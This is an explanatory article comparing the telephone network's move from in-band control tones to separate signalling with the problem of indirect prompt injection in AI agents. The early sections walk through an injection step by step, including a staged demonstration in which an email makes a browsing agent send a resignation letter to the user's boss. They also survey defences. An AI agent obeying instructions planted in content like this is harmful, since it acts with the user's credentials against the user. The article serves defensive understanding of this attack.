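# Moving instructions out of the content channel, from telephone signalling to AI agents

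## Instruction channels, indirect prompt injection and the telephone comparison

In-band signalling sends control signals over the same channel that carries users' content. For much of the twentieth century, telephone networks sent the tones that controlled calls over the same circuits as callers' voices, and callers learned to forge them. Out-of-band signalling sends control signals over a channel that users' content cannot enter. In 1976 the Bell System, the AT&T-led group that ran most of the American telephone network, began moving its call-control signals onto a separate data network, and forged tones stopped working on the circuits it converted.

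AI agents now have a similar problem. An agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, such as reading files, browsing or sending mail. Its instructions and the web pages, emails and documents it works on all reach it as text, so a stranger who can get a sentence in front of the agent can try to give it orders. Security researchers often explain this by comparing it to the telephone network, and a few of them think the comparison suggests a solution. How useful the comparison is depends partly on whether any technology has, at large scale, stopped obeying instructions found in its content. The candidates are telephony, database queries, web pages, program memory and office documents.

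### Content and instructions

A content channel carries material that the receiver should store, pass on or use as information, while an instruction channel carries directions it should follow. One wire or email can serve as both, in which case the receiver needs a way to tell instructions from content.

People also confuse content with instructions. *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), by Austria's computer emergency response team, CERT.at, tells the story of a chief executive who forwarded a phishing email to a secretary with a vague request to handle it. The executive wanted the secretary to check whether the email was genuine and act accordingly, but the secretary took the request to mean "do what this email demands". The secretary had treated content the executive passed on as an instruction backed by the executive's authority. The opposite mistake occurs when a customer types a note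 to the printer into the field for a T-shirt's text, and the note is printed on the shirt.

### How text reaches an agent

A language model takes a single input, a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers turn a model into an agent by wrapping it in ordinary software that assembles this sequence. The sequence starts with the system prompt, in which the developer describes the agent's job and the tools it may call, followed by the user's request. If the model outputs a tool call, such as a search of the mailbox, the software runs the search and appends the results to the sequence, and the model computes its next output from the whole sequence. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. The software also adds documents it retrieves from a company's files to the same sequence.

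The result is the token stream, a single sequence containing both instructions and untrusted text (text that neither the developer nor the user wrote). *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024), a Microsoft paper, describes models as operating on "boundary-less streams of tokens", which is slightly too strong for current products because they mark boundaries with role tags. As *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains, these tags label each stretch as system prompt, user message, tool output or the model's own words, and each role has a rank. System prompts outrank user messages, and the model should treat tool output as information, not as commands. OpenAI likewise assigns authority levels to instructions from itself, developers and users so that a model can settle conflicts between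 them.

The tags sit in the same stream as everything else, and only training makes a model treat them differently from other text. Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers on models' internal activations, using identical passages wrapped in different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. On injected text, the classifiers' output matched the role that the text imitated instead of the role on its tag. For example, they classified text in a web page as user text if it sounded like a user. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attackers' success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. That last result is a correlation, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that role tags work as a barrier.

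Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, put the difficulty in mathematical form. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a given token gets the same embedding whether the developer wrote it or a stranger did. Suppose someone tries to work out, from a representation inside the model, whether trusted or untrusted text produced it, and suppose the two are equally common. The lowest error rate that anyone can reach is

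P = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie, from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). If TV is 0.98, the best possible guesser still gets 1% of cases wrong. The error reaches zero only when there is no overlap at all.

Instructions and data both use words like "the" and "you", so their raw embeddings certainly overlap. But the model's decisions come from later internal states, which also reflect context and position, and Pant and colleagues assume the overlap there instead of proving it. The theorem's conclusion depends on that assumption. It also rules out only a guarantee, not a low failure rate, although an attacker chooses the text and will look for cases that fall in the overlap. The theorem does not apply to some designs, such as models that process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders, or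 agents in which a program outside the model decides which tool calls may go ahead.

### An injection, step by step

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing to the model. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in untrusted text, such as a web page or an email, which an agent later retrieves while working for someone else. The research paper *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) dates the direct form to September 2022 and the indirect form to 2023.

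OpenAI gave a clear example in December 2025. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the agent mode in the company's Atlas browser, which views pages, clicks and types for the user. CyberScoop, a security news outlet, described OpenAI's demonstration, which was staged.

An attacker sends the user an email containing instructions for the user's AI agent to send a resignation letter to the user's boss. The email sits in the inbox until the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent goes through the inbox to do this, and the mail tool returns the attacker's email along with the others. The token stream now holds the developer's instructions, the user's request and the attacker's text. If the model treats the attacker's text as an instruction, it next outputs a call to the mail-sending tool with a resignation letter inside.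 The software is built to run the model's calls, so it sends the letter to the boss, and the agent never writes the out-of-office reply.

Every conventional part of this system worked as designed. The mail tool returned the mail it had, and the mail server accepted a message from a logged-in user. Hines and colleagues write that the attacker's instructions run in the user's session with the user's credentials, while the user is a bystander who probably doesn't know an attack is under way.

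Examining the wording more closely would not help much either, because the agent needs to know where a sentence came from and can't reliably tell that from the sentence itself. Hines and colleagues give the example of a polite request to transfer fifty dollars to a numbered account. The request is an ordinary errand when it comes from the user, but an attack when it appears in a document that the user asked the agent to summarise. They also point out that injections can happen by accident, when an agent acts on directions that an honest author wrote for a human reader.

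### What the telephone comparison is supposed to show

Several authors have compared all this with the telephone network's old trouble, and they draw quite different lessons from it.

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, February 2024) traces injection attacks back to callers who played a 2,600 Hz tone into a payphone, forging the signal to the exchange that a phone had hung up. Telephone companies eventually separated control from data, so callers could no longer imitate a command with sound. The paper argues that models likewise need an interface with separate inputs for the prompt and the data, much as a parameterised query gives a database its command and the user's text separately. The prototype has such an interface, but it then joins the two inputs into one sequence, so the model itself still has only one channel. The prototype marks the two parts with reserved separator tokens and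 relies on training to make the model ignore instructions in the data.

In a March 2024 paper, Hines and colleagues describe an intermediate stage in telephony, when control tones shared the line with speech but used their own frequencies. This kept conversations from setting off the switches by accident, but it didn't stop people who made the tones on purpose. The paper overstates how separate the frequencies were, since an ordinary handset could send a 2,600 Hz tone down the line, which is why the trick worked. Hines and colleagues consider language models worse off than even these early telephone systems, because control and data share the "frequency space" as well as the channel. They compare their own defence, which alters untrusted text so that a model can recognise it, to the intermediate stage. They would prefer the full equivalent of out-of-band signalling, in which control tokens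 would enter through a separate channel and the model would "(somehow)" respond only to instructions from that channel. They write that this is "not feasible in any straightforward way" with current architectures.

In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, published on the blog Schneier on Security in May 2024, security technologist Bruce Schneier recalls that AT&T could change the tones, complicate them or try to keep them secret. None of this removed the weakness, because data and control used the same channel. The remedy was to split them. Schneier writes that "unlike the phone system, we can't separate an LLM's data from its commands", because data is meant to affect what a model does, and this is a large part of what makes models useful.

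Schneier's history is slightly imprecise. He credits SS7 (Signalling System No. 7, a standard in which data links carry the control messages for many voice circuits) with moving signalling out of the voice channel, and he places the change between the phone and the switch. The Bell System had started earlier with Common Channel Interoffice Signaling (CCIS), which ran between switching offices. This doesn't weaken his argument about models, but it makes the change look tidier than it was.

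Schneier's argument is half right. A telephone exchange never had to interpret the conversation, so engineers could separate the voice path from call control without making the service worse for callers. An agent that summarises an email has to let the email shape its output. This is probably the most important difference between the two cases. But Schneier conflates two ways in which data affects a model. Training data changes the model's parameters, whereas text in a prompt changes only what the model does with that prompt, and an indirect injection like the one in OpenAI's demonstration requires only the second. Even if data should affect an agent's behaviour, it doesn't follow that the agent should obey instructions in the data. A summary can depend on every word of an email without the agent obeying an instruction in that email to send a resignation letter.

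Some tasks blur the line between instructions and content. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. The email's author then determines whether the agent adds a meeting, and on what date. The researchers call such tasks the deepest open problem in the area. Telephony has no obvious equivalent.

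Schneier ended the 2024 essay with the hope that some researcher would one day separate the two paths. In a later essay, *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which shares its title with the research paper, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues write that prompt injection "isn't something we can fix in current LLM technology". They advise defenders to assume that malicious instructions will get in and to limit what those instructions can do, for example by restricting the actions an agent may take.

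CERT.at gave similar advice in December 2025, also starting with the 2,600 Hz tone. A language model's instructions and data can both be plain English, with no formal rules for quoting one inside the other, and CERT.at had seen no equivalent of a database's prepared statement. It recommended narrow permissions and controls outside the model, preferably conventional software with fixed rules.

Narisetty and colleagues, writing in June 2026, are the most careful about the history. They mention telephone signalling in a parenthesis, "as an analogy, not as a claim about why SS7 was designed". This caution matters because Hines and colleagues list immunity to interference and better use of bandwidth alongside fraud protection among the advantages of out-of-band signalling. If telephone companies had good commercial reasons to make the change anyway, we can infer little from its success about whether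 the makers of AI agents would adopt separation for security alone.

Narisetty and colleagues also stretch the term "out-of-band" to cover defences in which a fixed policy outside the model checks the agent's actions. With such a defence, untrusted text still enters the token stream and may still mislead the model. The protection comes afterwards, when a program refuses to carry out the resulting action. That may be good enough, but it differs from the Bell System's remedy, which moved the control signals themselves to another channel.

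### When a channel counts as retired

To say whether telephony or anything else has really stopped taking instructions from its content, one needs a definition of stopping. The yardstick applied to each case here is this reference's own and not an established standard. An in-band instruction channel counts as retired when:

1. the receiver no longer acts on instructions in content;
2. this holds for nearly all equipment in use;
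3. no compatibility feature brings the channel back.

The first condition is stricter than a low attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. A filter that stops 98 forged commands out of 100 leaves the channel open, since the receiver still acts on the other two. For an agent, the receiver is the model together with the software that runs its tool calls. The channel can therefore still be closed when the model falls for an injection, as long as something else reliably prevents the action.

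The second condition is there because a sound design can coexist for decades with the equipment it was supposed to replace. The third covers a less obvious failure, in which attackers exploit new equipment that still accepts the old signals so that it can work with older machines.

Each case also needs an account of what attackers did next, because fraud can continue by other means even when a channel meets all three conditions. In telephony, attackers eventually targeted the separate signalling network.

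## How the Bell System moved call control off the voice circuit

In the 1960s a long-distance call usually passed through several switching offices, connected by circuits called trunks. The offices at the two ends of a trunk had to exchange two kinds of signal. Supervisory signals showed whether the trunk was idle or busy and whether someone had answered or hung up. Address signals gave the number the caller wanted. The Bell System mostly sent both in-band, as tones within the frequency range of speech.

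### A long-distance call in tones

Most American long-distance trunks used a single 2,600 Hz tone for supervision, which was on when the trunk was idle and off when it was in use. Offices sent addresses in a multifrequency code in which each digit was a pair of tones sounded together. Telephone World's *Telephone Signaling System Technologies* lists the pairs, which drew on six frequencies between 700 and 1,700 Hz. The digit 1, for example, was 700 Hz plus 900 Hz. Push-button phones used different pairs, so an ordinary phone could not dial in this code.

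Suppose office A wanted to pass a call to office B.

1. While the trunk was idle, each office sent 2,600 Hz towards the other.
2. A chose the trunk and stopped its tone. Equipment at B registered the change, connected a digit receiver and briefly interrupted its own tone to show that it was ready.
3. A sent a "key pulse" signal, then the digits, then a "start" signal.
4. B used the digits to pick the next trunk and went through the same steps with the next office. The last office in the chain rang the phone.
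5. When someone answered, the tone coming back towards the caller stopped, and the equipment at the caller's end began to charge for the call.
6. When the caller hung up, A restored its tone and B released the trunk.

Older systems had signalled by changing the level or direction of a direct current. That stopped working once the Bell System adopted carrier transmission, which carries many conversations on one line and can't pass direct current. As Ritchie and Menard (1978) explain in *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling*, the on and off states of the 2,600 Hz tone replaced the two states of the current. Newell, an engineer who described the single-frequency system when it was new, pointed out that a tone in the voice range would work on any trunk that could carry speech, whatever its length or type.

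Tones also suited the electromechanical switches of the time, which were built from relays and moving contacts. A detector could turn a tone into an on-off state that a relay could act on. A signal that arrived on a trunk always concerned that trunk, so the office needed no equipment to match it to a call.

### The blue box

A blue box was a small tone generator with 12 or 13 buttons. Its user began with a free call, usually to a toll-free number, and played 2,600 Hz into the phone while the call was ringing. The far office treated the tone as a hang-up and dropped the call. When the tone stopped, the office treated the trunk as newly seized and connected a digit receiver. The user then keyed in another number in multifrequency code, and the far office put the call through. ProjectMF, a working simulation of the old network, reproduces the far office's responses.

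At the near end, the caller's phone was still off the hook, so the local equipment kept the original call open and went on recording it as a call to the toll-free number. Kleinfield notes in *Captain Crunch's secrets, or beating the phone system* (New York Times, 1978) that the billing machinery recorded only that free call.

Bell had published the tone frequencies needed to build a blue box. The Bell System Technical Journal printed them in 1954 and again in 1960, according to the Computer History Museum's *Telephone "Blue Box"*. *Phreaking Politics in Modern America* (Bruggeman, 2026) also describes an advertisement in Popular Mechanics that compared automatic dialling to playing a tune, and a Bell film that included recordings of the tones. In Slate's *Secrets of the Little Blue Box* (2011), a reprint of Ron Rosenbaum's 1971 Esquire article, a blue-box maker said he built his first box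 within about twelve hours of finding an article that listed the frequencies in an engineering library.

Secrecy would not have protected the system for long, though. Joe Engressia, a blind student with perfect pitch, could whistle 2,600 Hz, and a toy whistle from a cereal box produced the same tone.

### Filters, detection and prosecution

Bell could have filtered 2,600 Hz out of customers' lines before it reached a trunk. But that frequency lies inside the speech band, so the filter would also have removed part of callers' voices, and Bell would have needed filters wherever calls entered the long-distance network. Bell could also move the supervisory tone above the speech band, out of callers' reach. Telephone World mentions that some trunks used 3,750 Hz. This only worked on lines able to carry the higher frequency, and it left the digit tones in the speech band.

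In the 2016 mailing-list thread *phone fun, was GeoIP database issues and the real world consequences*, former toll technician Larry Sheldon recalled Bell engineers redesigning long-distance equipment and plant staff modifying or replacing it to defeat "the Blue Box Boys". He remembered the hours this took but gave no figures for its results.

The evidence on detection is better. In *Fun with Dick and Jane*, a 1978 article in AT&T's own magazine, Gum and Oxford say Bell Laboratories began developing detection equipment in the early 1960s, partly to find out how common the fraud was. Automatic units scanned long-distance trunks for signs of it. Billing records also helped, because a blue-box call appeared in them as a long call to a number that people had no reason to call for long. Full Disclosure's *Death of the Blue Box* (1991) reprints testimony that telephone company lawyers gave to a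 federal wiretap commission in the 1970s. One of them, Neil Beller of Central Telephone in Nevada, explained that nobody talks to an airline's information office for half an hour. When his company saw a call like that in its records, it attached a recorder to the line to check for control tones.

By 1978, Kleinfield reported, computerised equipment could detect a blue-box call and print the caller's number almost at once. New York Telephone had installed some of the latest machines the previous summer and had since rounded up about 35 boxes. But the equipment did not yet cover the whole network, and users who made short calls from payphones were hard to catch.

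Detecting a fraudulent call did not identify the caller. Between April and October 1973, Central Telephone gave the FBI about 32 suspect numbers in Las Vegas. Five cases reached indictment, and prosecutors declined seven. The FBI's agent knew of no federal law against owning a blue box, so agents had to show that a suspect had used one. That meant entering a home within minutes of a call, which the agent thought almost impossible in the apartment blocks of a large city. AT&T's attorney, William Caming, said the company had been involved in about a thousand cases in a decade, most of them in less favourable circumstances. One nationwide investigation took 14 Bell companies ten months and ended in 20 arrests.

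Those who did reach court were usually convicted. By Gum and Oxford's count, police arrested 160 people for using boxes in 1976 and courts convicted 144. Full Disclosure concluded that new technology, not the law, had ended the problem. The testimony supports the claim that the law didn't end it, since a thousand cases in ten years is few if the fraud was nearly as common as newspapers reported. Bruggeman cites Wall Street Journal articles suggesting that tens of thousands of Americans had tried phone phreaking by the mid-1970s.

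### How much the fraud cost

Estimates of the losses differ by a factor of fifty. Gum and Oxford put the provable losses from electronic devices at about $1 million a year and concede that the true total might be many times higher. Rosenbaum told Nieman Storyboard's *Annotation Tuesday!* that an internal telephone company memo had put the losses at $50 million a year.

Neither figure is very reliable. The low one leaves out everyone Bell failed to catch, and the high one comes from a second-hand account that doesn't explain how the memo calculated it. A total that prices every stolen call at the full rate would also overstate the lost revenue, because many people who called Tokyo to hear the weather forecast would never have paid for the call.

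A third figure often cited here, $27 million for 1977, covers all long-distance fraud, including calls on stolen credit-card numbers and calls billed to strangers. Kleinfield compares it with long-distance revenue of $18 billion, of which it is 0.15%. Even $50 million would have been less than 0.3% of that revenue. AT&T said it feared that losses would grow into the hundreds of millions if it stopped pursuing offenders.

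### Whether phreaking caused the change

In February 1978 the Bell System Technical Journal devoted an issue to CCIS. In its opening article, Ritchie and Menard list four limits of the old signalling:

- **Slow speed.** Signalling took one to two seconds on each link, and a call over several links could take 10 to 20 seconds to connect, most of it spent on signalling.
- **Limited signals.** The tones could carry supervision in both directions and an address in one, and almost nothing else. During a call, the only signal an office could send was a disconnect.
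- **Susceptibility to interference.** Signals on customers' circuits were open to interference and fraud. When a carrier system failed, the tones on many trunks went off together, which could seriously disrupt a switching office.
- **Cost.** Every voice channel needed signalling equipment at both ends.

The discussion of fraud takes up only half a sentence. Ritchie and Menard expected that once CCIS reached local offices, long-distance calls would connect in about two seconds. C. A. Dahlbom and J. S. Ryan, who wrote the issue's technical description, say the most common kind of long-distance call, which used three trunks, took about 10 seconds to connect with the old equipment and would take one or two with the new. The faster time also assumes electronic offices in place of electromechanical ones, but Dahlbom and Ryan credit signalling with most of the gain.

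Bell's engineers returned to the idea of separate signalling in the early 1960s. According to Ritchie and Menard, the timing came from Bell's planners realising that electronic switches would come to dominate the network and would need a new signalling system to reach their full potential. Retellings of this history tend to give fraud a much bigger part. *StruQ*, for instance, goes straight from the forged tone to the separation of control from data. The dates might seem to support that version, since Bell found its first blue box in 1961.

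International engineers were reaching similar conclusions about System No. 5, the in-band system then used on undersea cables. Dahlbom and Ryan list the engineers' main reservations as the delay after dialling, the delay in the answer signal, the small number of signals, address signalling in only one direction, and slow signalling in general, but do not include fraud among them.

The conversion plan is even less consistent with the popular story. P. K. Bohacek, A. L. Kalro and L. A. Tomko describe the algorithm used to choose which offices to convert each year. It maximised the number of trunks that could use CCIS, because the savings from new services and features depended on that number. The calculation did not include where fraud was worst. CCIS also removed the need for tone equipment at the ends of each trunk, and the three expected these and other equipment savings to far exceed the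 cost of the basic system by 1980. Converting some offices paid off even though Bell planned to replace them within two or three years.

Engineers writing in a public journal had a reason to say little about fraud, since phreaks had learned from earlier issues. Another Bell paper, *Stored Program Controlled Network* (1982), lists "improved security from fraud" as one of four advantages of the change, along with economy, faster connection and flexibility. Phreaking therefore probably added to the case for CCIS, but Bell would very likely have built the system without it. This supports Narisetty and colleagues' caution about the telephone companies' motives.

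### How CCIS set up a call

CCIS took supervisory and address signals off the trunks and put them on data links between the computers that controlled switching offices. The first links ran at 2,400 bits per second and carried messages in 28-bit units, each with 20 bits of information and 8 check bits for detecting errors. Because one link served many trunks, each message needed a label to identify its trunk. The 13-bit label could distinguish 8,192 trunks.

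Few pairs of offices shared enough trunks to justify a direct signalling link, so most offices sent their messages through signal transfer points, computers that read part of each message's label and forwarded it. The Bell System divided the country into ten regions and gave each region two of these points, either of which could handle the whole region if the other failed.

Dahlbom and Ryan trace a call from start to finish. In outline, between offices A and B, it went like this:

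1. A chose a trunk and sent B a message containing the trunk's label, routing information and the number. For a ten-digit number this took five units, or 140 bits, which a link could send in about 0.06 seconds.
2. A put a 2,010 Hz tone on the trunk. B looped the trunk's two directions together so that the tone came back, and A measured its strength.
3. If the strength was within limits, A removed the tone and reported over the data link that the path worked.
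4. B removed the loop, reported that the address was complete and rang the called phone. The caller heard the ringing over the trunk.
5. An answer message started the charge. Further messages ended the call and confirmed that the trunk was ready for the next one.

With this design, a caller who played 2,600 Hz down the trunk only sent a noise to the person at the other end, because the trunk had no detector for the tone. It also ended an old problem called talk-off, in which a caller's voice happened to resemble the control tone and cut off the call.

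In the analogue version, the signalling links were ordinary voice-grade channels with a modem at each end, physically much like the trunks they controlled. Callers could not reach these links because the network never switched a customer's call onto one. This kind of separation depends on who can reach a channel, so telephone companies had to keep guarding access long after they stopped using tones to control calls.

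### Why the voice path needed a new test

The tone in steps 2 and 3 replaced a check that the old system made automatically. When offices sent digits over a trunk and the call went through, this also proved that the trunk could carry sound. With the digits on a data link, two offices could complete all the signalling for a call whose voice path was dead, and the phone company could still charge the caller. CCIS therefore tested the voice path on every call, in parallel with the rest of the set-up so that the test added no delay.

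In the early 1960s, engineers considered a proposal to move only supervision to a common channel and leave the address on the individual trunks, so that its arrival would still show that the path worked. The international committee began with a similar compromise before it chose full separation. The compromise would have removed the most dangerous tone, since a blue box needed 2,600 Hz before it could do anything else, but the digits would still have travelled on the voice circuit, where a caller could imitate them.

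The continuity check left one tone on the voice path, but that tone could only help test whether the path worked, not choose a call's destination or start a charge.

### Why it took until 1976

In 1922 the Bell System began a commercial trial of common-channel signalling, in which many trunks share one signalling link. The trial, between New York and Philadelphia, used rotating mechanical distributors to send the signals for 30 trunks over one telegraph circuit. Eight of these systems served 240 trunks and stayed in service through the 1940s. Few other cities adopted the design, because few routes had enough trunks to justify it and the machinery was expensive to maintain. A later version used telegraph channels to signal for up to 18 trunks, but from the 1940s signalling on each trunk became the usual method.

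So separation was technically possible decades before anyone built a blue box, but it was impractical for most of the network because it demanded too much of the switching offices. An office using a shared link had to match every message to one trunk among thousands, store each message until the other end acknowledged it, and resend it if an error occurred. This was easy for a computer but beyond the ability of a frame of relays. Bohacek and colleagues state that CCIS was practical only on processor-controlled switches. Years of study had found no viable alternative for electromechanical offices, where tones worked well and Bell had already invested heavily in them.

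By the mid-1970s, two kinds of office were suitable for CCIS. The No. 4 ESS was a new electronic switch for long-distance traffic, and the No. 4A crossbar was an electromechanical switch that qualified where Bell had fitted it with a computer called the Electronic Translator System. *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling* (Crawford, Funk and colleagues, 1978) describes the crossbar offices as still the backbone of the network. If Bell had waited for new switches to replace them all, CCIS would have taken many more years to reach most of the traffic.

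International signalling developed in parallel. After the first transatlantic telephone cable opened in 1956, North American and European networks needed a common signalling system, and the CCITT, the international standards committee for telephony, adopted System No. 5. Some members doubted that an in-band system would be adequate for a larger, automatic worldwide network, so the committee agreed to study a successor. It approved the specification for System No. 6 in 1968, ran field trials with eleven participating organisations, and approved the final version in 1972. CCIS was a modified version of System No. 6, changed mainly because the American network had more trunks to label. The two systems could work together, but every undersea cable still used System No. 5 in 1978.

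### The conversion

CCIS entered service in May 1976 between a new No. 4A crossbar office in Madison, Wisconsin, and the first No. 4 ESS, in Chicago. Bell planned to convert about 30 crossbar offices a year from 1977 to 1979. The pace was limited by how much equipment Western Electric, Bell's manufacturing arm, could make and install, and by how much capital Bell could raise. In 1977 Bell converted 27 offices and installed eight new No. 4 ESS offices.

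A trunk could use CCIS only if the offices at both ends had it. If trunks ran evenly between all offices, converting half of the offices would convert only a quarter of the trunks, which Bohacek and colleagues call a "squaring effect". This effect made early progress look slow, and it is why the algorithm favoured offices with many connections to others already on the system.

Ritchie and Menard forecast that CCIS would serve about 80% of intertoll trunks, which connect long-distance offices, by 1985. They expected local offices to start joining in the early 1980s. Kleinfield's newspaper report made the bolder prediction that by 1981 blue-box calls would be almost impossible in much of the country.

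Early deployment went well. Bohacek and colleagues had predicted more than a hundred long-distance offices with CCIS by 1980. *Stored Program Controlled Network* counts over 160 at the end of 1981, with more than 400,000 trunks, and dates the first local offices to that year. It is less certain whether the network reached 80% on schedule in 1985, because a trunk count from 1981 doesn't show the percentage four years later. The break-up of the Bell System in January 1984 also left AT&T with only the long-distance network and gave local service to separate regional companies. NTIA (1986), a report from the US government's telecommunications agency, describes the network structures and routing arrangements that followed.

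The break-up also helps to explain why accounts disagree about when the tones ended. A mid-1980s date fits Ritchie and Menard's forecast, which covered only trunks between long-distance offices and left a fifth of those unconverted. ProjectMF dates the end of single-frequency and multifrequency signalling to the early 1990s, when the regional companies moved to SS7. Both dates can be roughly right because they apply to different trunks with different owners.

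Blue box fraud and tone signalling need not have ended at the same time either. Dahlbom and Ryan promised an end to fraudulent manipulation only "in an all CCIS environment", and the network stayed mixed for years. But a blue box needed a 2,600 Hz tone to seize a trunk, and Ritchie and Menard note that local trunks mostly used direct current or digital signals for supervision, even where they sent digits as tones. A 2,600 Hz tone had no effect on those trunks. Converting the long-distance trunks should therefore have removed most of the blue box's targets well before multifrequency digits disappeared. Telephone World dates the end of their limited use in the United States and Canada to the early 2000s.

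## Control tones that outlasted the change

Bell's conversion plan covered trunks between its long-distance offices. Control tones survived on other equipment, much of it belonging to other companies or countries. How much a caller could gain from a tone depended on what it controlled and whether the caller's voice could reach the equipment that responded to it.

### International circuits

System No. 5 was the most useful to phreaks of the tone-controlled systems still in use. It sent both supervision signals and called numbers as tones on the voice circuit, and its digits used the same six frequencies as Bell's. No country could replace it alone, because the exchanges at both ends of a circuit had to change. Callers could still reach it from a domestic network that had converted to separate signalling, because that network carried their tones as ordinary sound to any international circuit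 that still responded to them.

Blue boxing was therefore revived in Europe. After German reunification, the hackers' magazine Phrack reported that boxing was very easy in Germany, where most of the equipment was still mechanical, and that it usually began with a call to a toll-free number. Phreaking Wiki's *Blue box* describes boxing as popular in the early 1990s among people who traded pirated software and used computers to make the tones. The wiki attributes the revival to the International Telecommunication Union's publication in November 1988 of *Q.140*, a standard that defines System No. 5's signals. It offers no evidence for this, and Bell's journal had printed the digit frequencies by 1960, so cheap home computers seem a more likely cause.

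Conversion did not fully protect the United States from tones forged abroad. In March 1994 administrators at the Air Force's Rome Laboratory in New York found intruders in a network. *1996 Congressional Hearings* says the network's users worked on radar guidance and target tracking. Investigators traced the intruders to dial-up lines, and an informant pointed them to a hacker in Britain. According to the IT Law Wiki, Scotland Yard found the hacker "phreaking" through Colombia and Chile to New York. The wiki doesn't name the signalling system on those circuits, although System No. 5 would fit.

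The end of System No. 5 is hard to date. Phreaking Wiki puts the end of blue boxing in the mid to late 1990s. The ITU's page for Q.140, last updated in 2001, lists the standard as in force, but a standard can remain in force long after the last circuit using it has been shut down. MITRE's *CAPEC-5*, an entry in a catalogue of attack methods, warns that countries with old telephone equipment may still be vulnerable, but doesn't name any.

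### Payphone coins

In 1977, a year after CCIS entered service, AT&T introduced a new set of in-band tones. Telephone World's *ACTS* describes the Automated Coin Toll Service, which began in Phoenix, Arizona, and replaced operators in collecting money for long-distance calls. The payphone sent one burst of tone for a nickel, two for a dime and five for a quarter. Network equipment counted the bursts while a recorded voice asked for more coins. The network also sent tones to the local exchange to make the phone keep or return the money, preceding each with a brief 2,600 Hz signal.

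Phreaks built "red boxes" that imitated the coin bursts so they could call without paying, and the most they could gain was the price of the call.

The tones stayed because "dumb" coin phones relied on the network to set the rate, count the deposit, time the call, cut it off and return coins. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator, describes this arrangement in *AT&T Communications Application to Discontinue Interstate Sent-Paid Coin Service Granted* (2001). In May 2001, AT&T applied to end the service. The FCC withheld automatic approval after objections, then approved the application in October after AT&T produced a plan that gave users more notice.

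AT&T finished withdrawing a year later. Telephone World says it did so because mobile phones and prepaid cards had taken most of the business, newer payphones did their own billing, and the old service needed expensive trunks. It doesn't list fraud as a reason. Local companies had a similar system, and Frontier, probably its last sizeable user, seems to have left the payphone business around the end of 2022. So AT&T never moved the coin tones to a separate channel, and they disappeared along with the phones that needed them.

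### Wawina

Small exchanges were a low priority for conversion. The Northern Telephone Company of Minnesota served fewer than 40 customers in Wawina, and an analogue carrier system connected them to the switching office in Duluth. According to Telephone World's *Wawina, MN Telephone Sounds*, the system used 2,600 Hz supervision and multifrequency digits, and was the last of its kind in the continental United States.

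Callers could still blue-box this last trunk, and the site has recordings of someone doing so with an old computer program. The forged digits reached only other numbers on the Wawina exchange, so a caller could reach only a few dozen people in Minnesota. The recordings come from calls over MCI, because AT&T blocked the tones by muting the caller's side of the line until someone answered. AT&T could do this without changing the equipment in Wawina, but the muting protected only the calls that AT&T carried.

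On 15 June 2006 a digital carrier replaced the analogue one, thirty years and a month after the first CCIS link opened. An enthusiast had set up a voicemail box for farewells, and it collected more than two hours of messages. One came from Joe Engressia, who had whistled 2,600 Hz as a student.

### Emergency lines and R2

Multifrequency digits remained in use in the United States after Wawina stopped using them. When someone dials 911, older equipment sends the caller's number to the emergency answering point as tones, on the same trunk as the call. Columbia University's *The Existing Wireline and Wireless 911 System* gives Centralized Automated Message Accounting (CAMA) trunks as the typical example. On newer links, the number travels in a data message instead, according to the test-equipment maker GL Communications.

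Intrado's *Legacy Networking Gateway* (2026), a brief from a supplier of emergency-call systems, says many answering points still rely on CAMA or other old connections. It is unclear how many use tones. Intrado told TechNadu that internet-based 911 networks serve about 66% of the American population, but the remaining third includes old connections that don't use tones. INCOMPAS (2026), a trade association of competing carriers, complains that established local companies still insist on older circuit-switched connections for 911. Those connections can also have separate signalling.

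Replacement is under way. According to the FCC's *Facilitating Implementation of Next Generation 911 Services (NG911)* (2026), authorities had made more than 190 requests since March 2025 to begin the first phase of the move, covering over 2,200 answering points, and one request for the second phase.

The tones on these trunks identify the caller but don't choose a destination or start a charge. A 911 call is free, so there is no toll to avoid. But a false number could send help to the wrong address, so these tones could do more harm than Wawina's.

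Outside North America, many networks adopted R2, which also sends digits as tones. An undated Telephone World page describes it as still widely used. In its standard form, R2 puts supervision above the speech band, or in separate bits on digital lines, so a caller can't seize a trunk by making a noise. Engineers considered a similar compromise in the early 1960s.

### Tones that stayed in-band by design

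Phone companies have had little reason to remove two other kinds of in-band signal. One is the keypad tone that a caller sends to a voice menu. The menu can't distinguish a keypress from a recording of one, but this hardly matters, because a recording can only select options that the company offers to every caller.

The other is caller identification. The exchange sends the caller's number in-band between the first and second rings (Sherr, Cronin and colleagues, 2005, *Signaling vulnerabilities in wiretapping systems*). The number travels over the called person's own line, so the person best placed to forge it there is usually the called person, who is also the one reading the display.

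*Telephony Fraud and Abuse*, a set of lecture slides by Francillon, traces caller-ID fraud to networks that accept whatever number the originating side supplies. SS7 and most internet calling protocols don't authenticate that number. A false number therefore travels through the separate signalling channel before the in-band tone repeats it at the end.

An in-band signal is tolerable when anyone able to send it already has the authority it carries, or would gain little by faking it. The 2,600 Hz tone met neither condition, since it gave customers the powers of a switching office. Keypad tones usually meet at least one, but not when a menu offers something worth stealing. By the 1980s many companies let travelling employees phone the office switchboard, key in a code and make long-distance calls at the company's expense, so anyone who learned the code could do the same.

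### Toll fraud without forged control tones

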